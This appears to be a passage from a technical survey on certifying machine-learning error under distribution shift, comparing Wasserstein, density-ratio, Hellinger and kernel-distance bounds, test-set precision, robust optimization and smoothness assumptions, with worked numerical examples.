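If the largest possible loss is 1, an average error ε of 0.01 puts no limit on the error at a given input in 17 or more dimensions. Reducing ε through better training helps less as the number of dimensions d grows, because halving the tallest possible spike in the error requires dividing ε by 2^(d+1), which is 4 in one dimension and 2,048 in ten. Limiting higher derivatives makes reductions in ε more effective, because it rules out spikes with sharp tips. By an inequality in the geometry paper *Uniqueness of blowups and Lojasiewicz inequalities* (2013), limiting the s-th derivative raises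 the exponent of ε in the bound from 1/(d+1) to s/(d+s).

The relevant dimension can be much lower than the number of input coordinates, such as pixels. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) assumes that the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface in the input space. It shows that when networks are trained with a penalty on their Lipschitz constant, their average squared distance from an ideal solution shrinks as the training set grows. Since the networks share a limit on their slope, the same argument about spikes shows that they also converge at every point of the surface. The rate of convergence depends on the dimension of the surface.

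The spike formula describes the worst function compatible with ε, and ordinary training may not produce it. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, studied least squares with one input and noisy answers, where the fitted function may have a slope of at most 1. They prove that, for n training examples and a reasonably regular density p, the error at x is with high probability at most a constant times

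(log n / (n · p(x)))^(1/3).

The product n · p(x) acts as a local sample size. Where training data are a thousand times scarcer, the limit on the error is only ten times higher, whereas the spike formula in one dimension would allow a spike 32 times as tall. So least squares controls the error locally even though it minimises only a global average. No other estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The result covers exact least squares over a smooth class of functions in one dimension, a setting far from that of a neural network trained on images.

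### Multiplying instead of adding

The density ratio gives a different bound, which needs no smoothness. Let p and q be the densities of P and Q, and let R be the largest value of q(x)/p(x) at any input. The deployment error is the average of e(x) · q(x)/p(x) under P, so

error on Q ≤ R · ε.

This is the earlier bound ε/C, with R = 1/C. Here ε multiplies R, the measure of shift, so the bound is informative as long as R is below B/ε. Halving ε doubles this limit.

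Suppose a spam filter misclassifies every message in Icelandic and classifies all others correctly, and 0.1% of the training mail is in Icelandic. Its in-distribution error is 0.001. An office in Reykjavik uses the filter and receives only Icelandic mail, of the same kind as in the training data. The density ratio is 1,000 on Icelandic messages, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals the true error because the filter gets every message wrong. If only a tenth of the office's mail were in Icelandic, the ratio on those messages would be 100, and both the bound and the true error would be 0.1.

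Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, used this bound to improve on feature matching. In their example, the images show either dogs or cats, and dogs make up half of the training images but only a quarter of the deployment images. If the features match exactly, a classifier must predict dogs equally often in both sets, so one that is perfect in training has an error of at least 25% in deployment. But when ε is zero, R · ε is zero for any finite R, so the features need not match. Allowing ratios up to 1.5 makes a perfect classifier possible here, because cats go from 50% to 75% of the images. Wu and colleagues therefore penalise only ratios above a chosen limit.

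In practice R is rarely known. If we knew the ratio q(x)/p(x) at every input, we could weight each training loss by it and calculate the deployment error instead of bounding it. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that the true ratio is usually unknown, and cites evidence that corrections based on an estimated ratio can have high variance even when the shift seems minor. Distances based on overlap, such as the Hellinger distance, average over the ratios instead of taking the largest.

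### Using both routes at once

The basic and multiplicative bounds fail on different shifts. Suppose again that the training readings spread evenly from 0 to 5 and that L = 0.2, but let ε = 0.01. If every reading rises by 0.1, the basic bound is only 0.03, while the density ratio is infinite because some readings now exceed 5. If deployment readings instead spread evenly from 4 to 5, the density ratio is 5 and the multiplicative bound is 0.05, but W1 is 2 and the basic bound is 0.41.

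A transport plan can combine the two. Draw pairs (x′, x) so that x follows Q, but let x′ follow any distribution whose density is at most k times that of P. The average error at x′ is then at most k · ε. If W_k is the least average distance that such a plan can achieve, the inequality at one input gives

error on Q ≤ k · ε + L · W_k.

With k = 1 this is the basic bound. If R is finite, setting k = R makes W_k zero and leaves the multiplicative bound. Tong and colleagues show that as k grows without limit, W_k falls to the average distance from Q to the support, which gives the bound for zero error.

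Intermediate values of k are useful when deployment inputs are concentrated and displaced. If readings are spread evenly from 4.1 to 5.1, the basic bound is 0.43 and the multiplicative bound is infinite. With k = 5, the plan can move the readings an average of 0.1 to the range from 4 to 5, so the combined bound is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

Dhouib and Maghsudi (2022), in *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation*, prove that this family of bounds is tight. For ε above zero, and ignoring the cap at B, the lowest bound over all k equals the largest possible deployment error for a function with slope L and average error ε. We can check this on the one-dimensional spike. Let P be uniform from 0 to 1, with L = 1 and ε = 0.01, and let every deployment input equal 0.5. A plan may then use the interval of length 1/k around 0.5, at an average distance of 1/(4k). The bound is 0.01k + 1/(4k),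 which is 0.26 at k = 1 and falls to its minimum at k = 5, where it equals the height of the tallest possible spike, 0.10.

A small ε can tighten the guarantee inside the support, provided that we know P in enough detail to compute W_k. The basic bound can't use that detail, because it describes the shift by W1 alone. Far outside the support, the L · W_k term dominates for every choice of k, so reducing ε makes little difference.

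### Probability amplification

A single deployment input outside the training support, however improbable, can make the largest density ratio infinite. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a less sensitive measure from earlier work by Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner. For an acceptable deployment error η, the weight ratio r(η) is the smallest value of P(S)/Q(S) among all sets of inputs S with Q(S) ≥ η. It lies between 0 and 1.

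For example, suppose that 0.5% of deployment inputs lie outside the training support and that the rest follow P. The largest density ratio is then infinite. But if we accept an error of 1%, the worst set contains the 0.5% of unseen inputs and another 0.5% of familiar ones, so r is about 0.5. If we accept only 0.5%, the worst set contains only unseen inputs, so r is zero.

The amplification theorem covers classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, and it assumes that the correct classifier belongs to the class under consideration. If r(η) is above zero, then with enough training examples, every classifier in the class that makes no mistakes on them has, with high probability, a deployment error of at most η. The proof adds one step to a classical result: a classifier that is wrong on a share η of deployment inputs must be wrong on a share of at least r · η of training inputs. A sample large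 enough to catch a mistake by every classifier with a training error of at least r · η therefore also rules out those with a deployment error above η. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(r · η). With η = 1% and r = 0.001, the sample must rule out training errors of one in 100,000, which takes more than a thousand times as many examples as without shift.

Aaronson and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover most of the cases that matter in practice, because deployment may include inputs that never occur in training, and r may then be zero. They therefore require overlap only on the features that the learned classifier or the correct one uses. Suppose that the top-left pixel is red in every training photo of a cat or dog but yellow in deployment. The two distributions of photos don't overlap. The guarantee still holds for a classifier that ignores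 the pixel, as long as the features it does use overlap and the correct answer does not depend on the pixel either. A classifier that reverses its answer when the pixel turns yellow is also right on every training photo, but it is wrong on every deployment photo. The guarantee does not cover this classifier, because it uses the pixel, whose training and deployment values don't overlap. Smoothness would not necessarily help, since the bounds also depend on how steeply the classifier responds to that pixel.

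In another experiment, on US census data, a linear model was trained to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000, then tested on people in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 input columns the model used.

| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| about 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| about 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

These are averages of the accuracies on the two income groups. The in-distribution errors differ by 0.1 percentage points and the deployment errors by 9.5. The experiment does not test the theorem directly, because the researchers measured the shift in each column separately, while the theorem concerns the columns jointly. The relation between the columns and income may also differ between the states, which would violate the covariate shift assumption. Still, anyone choosing between the two models by ε alone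 would have picked the one that did far worse in Texas.

### How precisely a test set measures ε

We never observe ε itself, only the average loss ε̂ on a held-out test set. If the n test examples are independent draws from P that played no part in training, and each loss lies between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε ≤ ε̂ + B · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For B = 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039 with 1,000 examples, 0.012 with 10,000 and 0.0012 with a million. Each extra decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many examples. The margin does not depend on the dimension of the inputs, so a test set measures the average error as well in a million dimensions as in one.

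This margin hardly affects the basic bound. With ε̂ = 0.02 and 10,000 examples, the two sigmoids have an informative radius of at least 0.194, compared with 0.196 if ε were exactly 0.02. The multiplicative bound multiplies both the error and the margin by the density ratio R, so at R = 20 the same margin raises the bound from 0.40 to 0.64.

Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when failures are rare. If every loss is 0 or 1 and none of the 10,000 examples fails, it still gives only ε ≤ 0.012, so the multiplicative bound becomes vacuous once the density ratio exceeds about 82. The exact probability of seeing no failures is (1 − ε)^n, which falls below 5% once ε exceeds about 3/n, or 0.0003. Using this smaller value of ε raises the largest usable ratio to about 3,300. But a small test set can miss a rare failure. A test set of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none in Icelandic,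 and the spam filter would then get a perfect score.

The margin must also grow if we use the test set to choose a model. To cover the best of M candidates, we replace ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin rises from 0.012 to 0.022.

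## Choosing and estimating the distance between distributions

A test set gives a usable estimate of ε. The distance between P and Q is harder to determine, because there are many distances to choose from and some are almost impossible to estimate from samples.

### A distance for each class of functions

The duality proof of the basic bound used only one fact about W1: it is the largest difference in averages over all functions with a slope of at most 1. The same proof works for other sets of functions. Let G be any such set, and define

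d_G(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_Q[g(x)] − E_P[g(x)]| over all g in G.

If the error function e, divided by some number M, belongs to G, then its average can change by at most M · d_G, so

error on Q ≤ ε + M · d_G(P, Q).

Statisticians call d_G an integral probability metric. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) shows how different choices of G give familiar distances.

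If G contains every function with values between 0 and 1, d_G is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues used this distance in their simplest bound. Some works, such as *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020), let the functions range from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance. Any loss between 0 and B qualifies with M = B, so the bound doesn't require the loss to be smooth. But when the distributions have disjoint supports, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

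The kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), goes to the other extreme. It uses a kernel such as k(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 for equal inputs and falls towards 0 as they separate. Weighted sums of such bumps, and limits of these sums, form a space of functions with a norm, and G contains the functions whose norm is at most 1. The distance then has an explicit formula:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

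where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. With this kernel, every function in G has a slope of at most 1, so the MMD never exceeds W1. But every function in the space also has derivatives of all orders. The absolute error |f − f*| usually has a corner wherever f crosses f*, and then no value of M is large enough.

The discrepancy D of Ben-David and colleagues also fits the pattern. Its class G contains the disagreements |h − h′| between pairs of available classifiers. If both the predictor and the target are in the class of classifiers, then e is one of these disagreements, and the bound is ε + D. Otherwise the bound needs a further term, such as λ. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, restate a later version by Zhao and colleagues, which replaces λ with the average difference between the correct answers in training and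 in deployment. Under covariate shift this difference is zero. They state the theorem for any class of predictors, but it needs the target to belong to the class, as the constant predictor from the earlier counterexample shows. If the class contains only constant functions, every disagreement is constant and the discrepancy is zero, so the theorem would give a bound of 0.01 when the true error is 1.

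To compare three of these distances, suppose that every training reading is 5 and every deployment reading is 5 + t.

| Shift t | MMD | W1 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 5 | 1 |

Enlarging G makes it more likely to contain the error function, but never reduces the distance and may increase it. So the less we assume about smoothness, the closer P and Q must be. On the sensor's scale from 0 to 10, W1 is at most ten times the total variation distance, so two distributions that are close in total variation are also close in W1. The first row shows that distributions can be close in W1 but far apart in total variation.

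### A bound from overlap, without smoothness

The total variation bound uses only the maximum of the loss. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) obtain a better bound from the Hellinger distance H, also without assuming smoothness. The proof has to be different because H is not of the form d_G. It comes from the φ-divergences, which compare densities point by point, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial φ-divergence of the form d_G.

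Let p and q be the densities of P and Q, and define their overlap as

a = ∫ √(p(x) · q(x)) dx.

The overlap a is 1 if the distributions are equal and 0 if their supports are disjoint. The Hellinger distance is H = √(1 − a).

Now think of √p and √q as vectors with one coordinate for every input. Each has length 1, because a density integrates to 1, and their inner product is a. Let c(x) be 1 where the classifier is right and 0 where it is wrong. The product c · √p is a third vector. Its inner product with √p is the accuracy on P, 1 − ε, and so is its inner product with itself. We don't know its inner product with √q, so call that u. The Gram matrix lists all the inner products:

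| | √q | √p | c · √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| √q | 1 | a | u |
| √p | a | 1 | 1 − ε |
| c · √p | u | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |

The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative. Here it is a quadratic in u with a negative leading coefficient, so u must lie between its two roots. The lower root gives

u ≥ a(1 − ε) − √((1 − a²) · ε(1 − ε)).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, u² is at most the accuracy on P times the accuracy on Q. A lower limit on u is therefore also a lower limit on the accuracy on Q, as long as it is not negative. After simplifying,

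error on Q ≤ 1 − (a√(1 − ε) − √((1 − a²) · ε))².

If H is at most ρ, then a is at least 1 − ρ². Substituting this and multiplying out gives the form that Weber and colleagues publish:

error on Q ≤ ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε).

The condition that the lower limit on u is nonnegative becomes ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε. The bound equals 1 when ρ² = 1 − √ε, and the formula no longer applies at larger distances.

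| Hellinger distance | Bound, ε = 0 | Bound, ε = 0.01 | Bound, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Distance at which the bound is 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

These numbers are the best possible given only ε and H. The worst shift gives the classifier more of the inputs that it already gets wrong. If ε = 0.05 under P, making those inputs 13.2 times as frequent and the others correspondingly rarer gives a Hellinger distance of 0.5 and an error of 0.66, the largest the bound allows.

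For other losses with a known maximum, the same argument gives a bound that depends on the mean and variance of the loss on P. Both can be estimated from a held-out sample, and Weber and colleagues add margins for sampling error. The method uses only the losses, so it works for networks of any size or architecture. It also doesn't require covariate shift. If we measure H between distributions of inputs paired with their labels, the distance also reflects changes in the correct labels. Under covariate shift, it equals the distance between the input distributions alone.

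### How small shifts add up

For two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means are s apart, the overlap is e^(−s²/8). The bound reaches 1 when the overlap falls to √ε, which happens at

s = 2√(ln(1/ε)).

For ε = 0.05, this is about 3.5 standard deviations. The bound passes 0.5, the error of random guessing between two classes, at 1.15 standard deviations. Reducing ε to 0.0001 extends the limit only to 6.1, so a much better classifier helps little.

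Shifts of this size can be made up of small changes in many coordinates. When coordinates are independent, their total overlap is the product of their separate overlaps. Moving one coordinate by a tenth of a standard deviation leaves an overlap of 0.99875. If 1,200 coordinates each move that far, the total overlap is 0.99875 to the power 1,200, which is about 0.22, or √0.05, and the bound for a classifier with 5% error is vacuous. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the calculation doesn't carry over directly, but it shows how changes too small to notice in any one coordinate can together remove nearly all the overlap.

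### What Weber and colleagues certified

Weber and colleagues applied their method to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also certified a smaller image classifier on CIFAR-10 and two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The certificates hold with 99% probability. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate for a shift on a problem that large.

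Each certificate is a curve that bounds the error at every Hellinger distance. The formula above implies that, for any classifier with an error below 1, the curve stays below 1 over a range of distances. The advance was to make the calculation possible for a large network. Certifying EfficientNet-B7 on a particular new collection of photographs would still require knowing how far that collection is from ImageNet.

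The distance is easy to calculate when only the class frequencies change. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 such shifts for CIFAR-10 and Yelp, some of which removed classes or added unseen ones. The certificates held, but there was a clear gap between the bounds and the actual errors. One reason is that the Hellinger bound also allows for shifts concentrated on the classifier's mistakes, which a change in class frequencies may not be able to produce. Suppose ten classes are equally common in training and one disappears in deployment. The Hellinger distance is 0.23, and for ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.27. But no remaining input has become more than 10/9 times as frequent, so this shift cannot concentrate on the mistakes, and the density-ratio bound limits the error to 0.056.

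In another experiment, the certificate was nearly exact. Handwritten digits 0 to 4 were green and digits 5 to 9 were red in training, and the test set reversed the colours. The classifier learned to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets, taking a share γ of the images from the training distribution. The two distributions have disjoint supports, so the overlap a between P and the mixture is √γ. A classifier that uses only colour has ε = 0 and is wrong on all the recoloured images, so its error is 1 − γ. For ε = 0, the bound is 1 − a², which is also 1 − γ.

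They compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates on inputs with two coordinates and two classes, each a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1. The shift moved every input by the same amount and left its label unchanged. The Wasserstein certificate by Cranko and colleagues uses the model's Lipschitz constant, while the one by Sinha and colleagues needs the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The Sinha certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both Wasserstein certificates became looser for wider and deeper networks. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed with the size of the network.

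This result depends on the width of the clouds, because their overlap depends on the shift divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the Hellinger bound for ε = 0.05 would be vacuous after a shift of 0.035, while the Wasserstein bound for a loss with a slope of 1 would be only 0.085. The Hellinger bound is better for steep models and diffuse data, and the Wasserstein bound is better for smooth models and concentrated data.

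### Estimating a distance from samples

In practice we may have only samples from P and Q. We can estimate W1 by solving a linear program that matches one sample to the other with the smallest average distance between matched points. But two samples from the same distribution differ, so the W1 between them is positive even though the true distance is zero.

Suppose that inputs spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that we draw two samples of a million inputs each. Put a ball of radius r around every point of the first sample. The balls have a total volume of at most

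1,000,000 × 0.026 × r^20,

where 0.026 is the volume of a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1. At r = 0.58 this is only half the volume of the cube. On average, then, at least half of the second sample lies more than 0.58 away from every point of the first, and the sampled W1 is at least 0.29. With a slope of 1, the basic bound would add 0.29 to the error although nothing has shifted.

To halve the radius while covering the same volume in 20 dimensions, we need 2^20, or about a million, times as many points. In d dimensions the factor is 2^d, so the sampled distance falls like n^(−1/d). Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the estimation error is at most of this order for d above 2. In one dimension the error falls like n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it.

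The kernel distance avoids this problem. If the kernel is bounded, the error of its estimate falls like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, because the formula contains only averages of kernel values. *A Class of Dimension-free Metrics for the Convergence of Empirical Measures* (2021) gives general conditions on G for distances of this kind. The conditions limit how rich G can be, because a richer class contains more functions whose averages differ between two samples by chance. The class of all functions with a slope of at most 1 is too rich, and to use a smaller class we must know that it contains the error function.

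Total variation is at the opposite extreme, because two samples from continuous distributions share no points. The total variation distance between the samples is therefore 1 however close P and Q are, and more data does not help. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use W1 and the MMD, which can be estimated, to derive lower bounds on the true total variation distance. A lower bound can reveal a large shift, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. The Hellinger distance between samples has the same defect, and Weber and colleagues call estimating the true Hellinger distance largely an open problem. Their method needs no slope, but it relies on a distance that is usually unknown.

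On average, the sampled W1 is at least as large as the true W1. Its bias therefore makes the bound looser but not unsafe. Chen and Xia try to subtract the bias. They split each sample into halves P′, P″ and Q′, Q″, and estimate the squared distance as

½W(P′, Q′)² + ½W(P″, Q″)² − ½W(P′, P″)² − ½W(Q′, Q″)².

The last two terms measure the distance that sampling alone produces. In a test with Gaussian data in 70 dimensions, where the true shift moved the mean, this estimate stayed close to the true distance while the ordinary one was far too high. There is also a proof that the estimate converges, but it holds only for samples larger than some unspecified size.

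The correction can hide other kinds of shift. Suppose P is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of d independent coordinates, and Q has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The true W1 is about 0.5√d. When d is very large and the samples are not, the squared distance is about 1.25d for nearly every pair with one point from P and one from Q, 2d for two points from P, and 0.5d for two points from Q. The formula then gives 1.25d − d − 0.25d = 0. As d grows with the sample size fixed, the estimate shrinks toward zero relative to the true distance, so a bound that uses it could be too low.

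### A smaller radius for robust learning

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution. If the ball contains the true distribution P, this worst-case loss is at least the expected loss on P. But with n samples in d dimensions, the empirical distribution is typically about n^(−1/d) away from P, so in high dimensions the ball must be very large to contain P.

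A small radius can be enough, because the ball doesn't have to contain P as long as the worst average loss inside it is at least the average loss on P. For a single loss function whose slope L continues over long distances, the worst average over a ball of radius ρ is, as before, the sample average plus ρ · L. The sample average differs from the true average by about 1/√n, whatever the dimension. With 10,000 examples and a maximum loss of 1, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 0.012, so for L = 1 a radius of 0.012 is enough. By comparison, n^(−1/d) is 0.63 in 20 dimensions.

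Training chooses among many loss functions, so the guarantee must hold for all of them at once. Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gave the first such result for general losses and finite samples. The radius shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound has an extra term of order 1/n. The proof assumes that the family of losses is not too complex and that the tails of P are not too heavy. For W1, bounded data satisfy the tail condition.

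Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the extra term. They use W2, which averages squared distances, and assume bounded data and losses with smooth derivatives. They also require that no loss in the family be flat across the training distribution, since a larger ball would not raise the worst case of a flat loss. Their theorem covers a real shift as well. If ρ_n is the radius needed for sampling error, the worst loss over a ball of radius ρ also bounds the loss on every Q with

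W2(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρ_n).

With ρ = 0.2 and ρ_n = 0.05, for example, the guarantee extends to a W2 of 0.17.

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extended the exact guarantee on P to losses with corners, including those of networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero. The data and the parameters must still be bounded. The rate no longer depends on the number of input coordinates, but the constant grows at least as fast as √p, where p is the number of parameters. The required radius therefore scales at least like √(p/n), which is small only if there are many more examples than parameters. The constant also depends on a quantity that they estimate for linear and logistic regression but not for deep networks.

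The radius also has an upper limit. For each loss in the family, Le and Malick take the average distance that the mass of P must move to reach inputs where that loss is at its maximum. They define the critical radius as the smallest of these distances. Once the radius reaches this value, the worst case for some loss in the family is its maximum, so the guarantee is vacuous. In the earlier example, with all training readings at 5 and the maximum error at 10, the critical radius is 5, the same as the informative radius.

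These theorems solve the problem of having only a finite sample from P, but they do not measure the distance from P to Q. Protecting against a particular deployment distribution still requires choosing ρ large enough to cover it, and the error in estimating that distance from samples again shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d).

### Raw inputs or learned features

We can also measure distance on something other than the raw inputs. In the example with 1,200 shifted coordinates, suppose the classifier's mistakes depend on only one of them, so the other 1,199 increase the distance without affecting the error. The Hellinger distance in that one coordinate is 0.035, which lowers the bound for ε = 0.05 from 1 to 0.074.

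The features that a network computes can also leave out irrelevant coordinates. If the layers that compute them have Lipschitz constant L_φ and the final layer, which turns them into a prediction, has L_h, then

L_h · W1(features) ≤ L_h · L_φ · W1(inputs),

because no feature vector can move more than L_φ times as far as its input. The predictor's share of the bound is therefore never larger in feature space than the product on the right. It also requires only the slope of the final layer, which is often easy to calculate. For logistic regression, Chen and Xia show that it is a quarter of the length of the weight vector.

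The target's share may be much larger. If two inputs have almost the same features but different correct answers, the target is very steep as a function of the features, and if the features are identical it is not a function of them at all. Chen and Xia therefore drop the assumption of a smooth target. They pair training and deployment inputs by a transport plan, as in the basic bound, and add a small entropy penalty that makes the plan unique and quicker to compute. Their bound is

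error on Q ≤ ε + L_h · L′ · S_cov + L · S_cpt.

Here L′ and L are the slopes of the loss with respect to the prediction and the label. S_cov is the transport cost between the inputs or features, including the penalty. S_cpt is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. They call S_cpt a measure of concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

The name can be misleading, because S_cpt can be positive when that relation has not changed. If all readings move from 5 to 6 and the correct fraction is always x/10, the paired answers are 0.5 and 0.6, so S_cpt is 0.1. With no entropy penalty and a target of slope L_f*, S_cpt under covariate shift is at most L_f* · W1, so for the absolute error this bound is at least as tight as the basic one. However, estimating S_cpt requires labels from Q, and anyone who has those labels can measure the deployment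 error directly, so the bound is more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one.

Chen and Xia used it in this way on data from a competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. They trained a small network on 60 enzyme families, described by 20 raw input features, and estimated a bound for each of the other 120 families. The bounds mostly lay just above the measured errors. The concept term was large, and they conclude that this is why competitors found the temperature so hard to predict for unseen families. On PACS, a set of images in different styles, they measured distance in 2,048 learned features. The bound was looser there but followed the same trend as the error.

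Training on P alone can produce features as misleading as the oven map that subtracted 5 from the higher readings. If a network's only feature for the coloured digits is colour, reversing the colours hardly changes that feature's distribution, because about half the digits are green either way. S_cpt would reveal the problem, because the plan pairs green digits with green digits that have the opposite label. Unlabelled images could reveal it only if we measured the distance in features that also record the digit's shape.

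## Higher-order smoothness and extrapolation

The basic bound grows by the same amount for every unit of distance from the training data, however accurate the predictor is on that data. This is because it limits only the slope of the error, so the error could stay tiny up to the edge of the data and then immediately grow at the maximum rate. If the slope can change only gradually, the error cannot do this, and the bound just outside the data is much lower.

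To compare such assumptions, let Δ(x) = f(x) − f*(x) be the signed error, so the absolute error e(x) is |Δ(x)|. We use the signed error because |Δ| has no second derivative at its corners. As with the Lipschitz constants, we can bound the derivatives of Δ by adding the bounds for f and f*. For example, if the second derivatives of f and f* are at most M_f and M_f* in size, that of Δ is at most M_f + M_f*.

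The table orders four assumptions from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the largest possible error at distance r beyond the training data when Δ is exactly zero on a whole interval of training inputs.

| Assumption | Limit on Δ | Largest error at distance r |
|---|---|---|
| Hölder, with exponent α below 1 | changes by at most L · distance^α | L · r^α |
| Lipschitz | changes by at most L · distance | L · r |
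| Bounded k-th derivative | k-th derivative at most M in size | M · r^k / k! |
| Analytic | extends to complex inputs around the data | 0, as far as the extension reaches |

On a bounded range, each assumption implies the weaker ones, but the constants change. If Δ has a slope of at most L on a range of length D, it satisfies the Hölder condition with constant L · D^(1−α). For L = 0.1 on the sensor's scale from 0 to 10, the constant for α = 1/2 is 0.32. Both conditions then allow a change of 1 over a distance of 10. Over a distance of 0.1, the Lipschitz condition allows a change of 0.01 and the Hölder condition allows 0.1.

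### When the slope has no limit

The square root has no finite Lipschitz constant between 0 and 1, because its slope grows without bound near 0. But √x and √x′ never differ by more than √|x − x′|, so the function satisfies the Hölder condition with L = 1 and α = 1/2.

The transport proof of the basic bound still works if we replace each distance |x − x′| by its power |x − x′|^α. Since α is below 1, the average of these powers is at most the α-th power of the average distance. The result is

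error on Q ≤ ε + L · W1^α,

and the informative radius becomes ((B − ε)/L)^(1/α). With B = 1, ε = 0.02 and L = 2, the radius is 0.49 for a Lipschitz function and 0.24 for α = 1/2. Small shifts suffer most. A W1 of 0.01 adds 0.02 to the Lipschitz bound but 0.2 to the Hölder bound.

We can get a tighter bound by choosing the transport plan that minimises the average of |x − x′|^α. In the earlier example, where 2% of the readings move by 5, W1 is 0.1 and its square root is 0.32, while the average square root of the distance is 0.045.

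Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use this distance to study a simplified transformer. Its prompt contains inputs with noisy answers from an unknown task, and the model predicts the answer for one more input. They compare it with the Bayes predictor, which makes the best possible prediction from the prompt given how the tasks are drawn. If the inputs in the prompt shift, the mean squared difference between the two predictors changes by at most

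2(B_M + B_f) · (L + Λ) · W,

averaged over prompt lengths. Here L is the Hölder constant of the Bayes predictor and Λ that of the model, so they play the parts of the target's and the predictor's constants in the basic bound. W is the transport distance between whole prompts, computed from powers of distances. The factor in front comes from squaring, where B_M and B_f are the largest sizes of the model's outputs and the true answers.

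The theorem requires the Bayes predictor to be Hölder. Wakayama and Suzuki expect this when the task functions are smooth, the data are effectively bounded, and a small change to one example changes the Bayes prediction only slightly. Mixtures of linear regression tasks typically qualify.

### A limit on curvature

Suppose that |Δ| is at most ε at every point of an interval ending at b, which is a stronger condition than a small average error. Suppose also that the second derivative of Δ is at most M in size everywhere. To find how steep Δ can be at b, compare b with a point a distance h further inside. By Taylor's theorem, Δ(b − h) differs from Δ(b) − h · Δ′(b) by at most M · h²/2. The two values of Δ both lie between −ε and ε, so they differ by at most 2ε. Therefore

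|Δ′(b)| ≤ 2ε/h + M · h/2.

This limit is lowest at h = 2√(ε/M), where each term equals √(εM):

|Δ′(b)| ≤ 2√(εM).

This is Landau's inequality, named after Edmund Landau, who studied the problem in 1914. It requires the interval to be at least 2√(ε/M) long. For a shorter interval of length T, Balazard (2020), in *Autour d'un problème extrémal étudié par Edmund Landau*, gives the steepest possible slope at the edge as 2ε/T + M · T/2. Far enough from both edges of a long interval, the slope can reach only √2 · √(εM), because Δ must stay between −ε and ε on both sides.

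Beyond the edge, the slope can grow by at most M per unit of distance. At distance r, then,

|Δ| ≤ ε + 2√(εM) · r + M · r²/2.

No smaller upper bound follows from ε and M alone. An error can stay at −ε until a distance of 2√(ε/M) before the edge, then rise along a parabola with second derivative M. It reaches +ε at the edge with slope 2√(εM), and if it continues along the same parabola, it equals the bound at every r.

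For ε = 0.01, M = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the bounds are:

| Distance r beyond the edge | Lipschitz bound | Curvature bound | Both limits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 2.41 | 1.69 |

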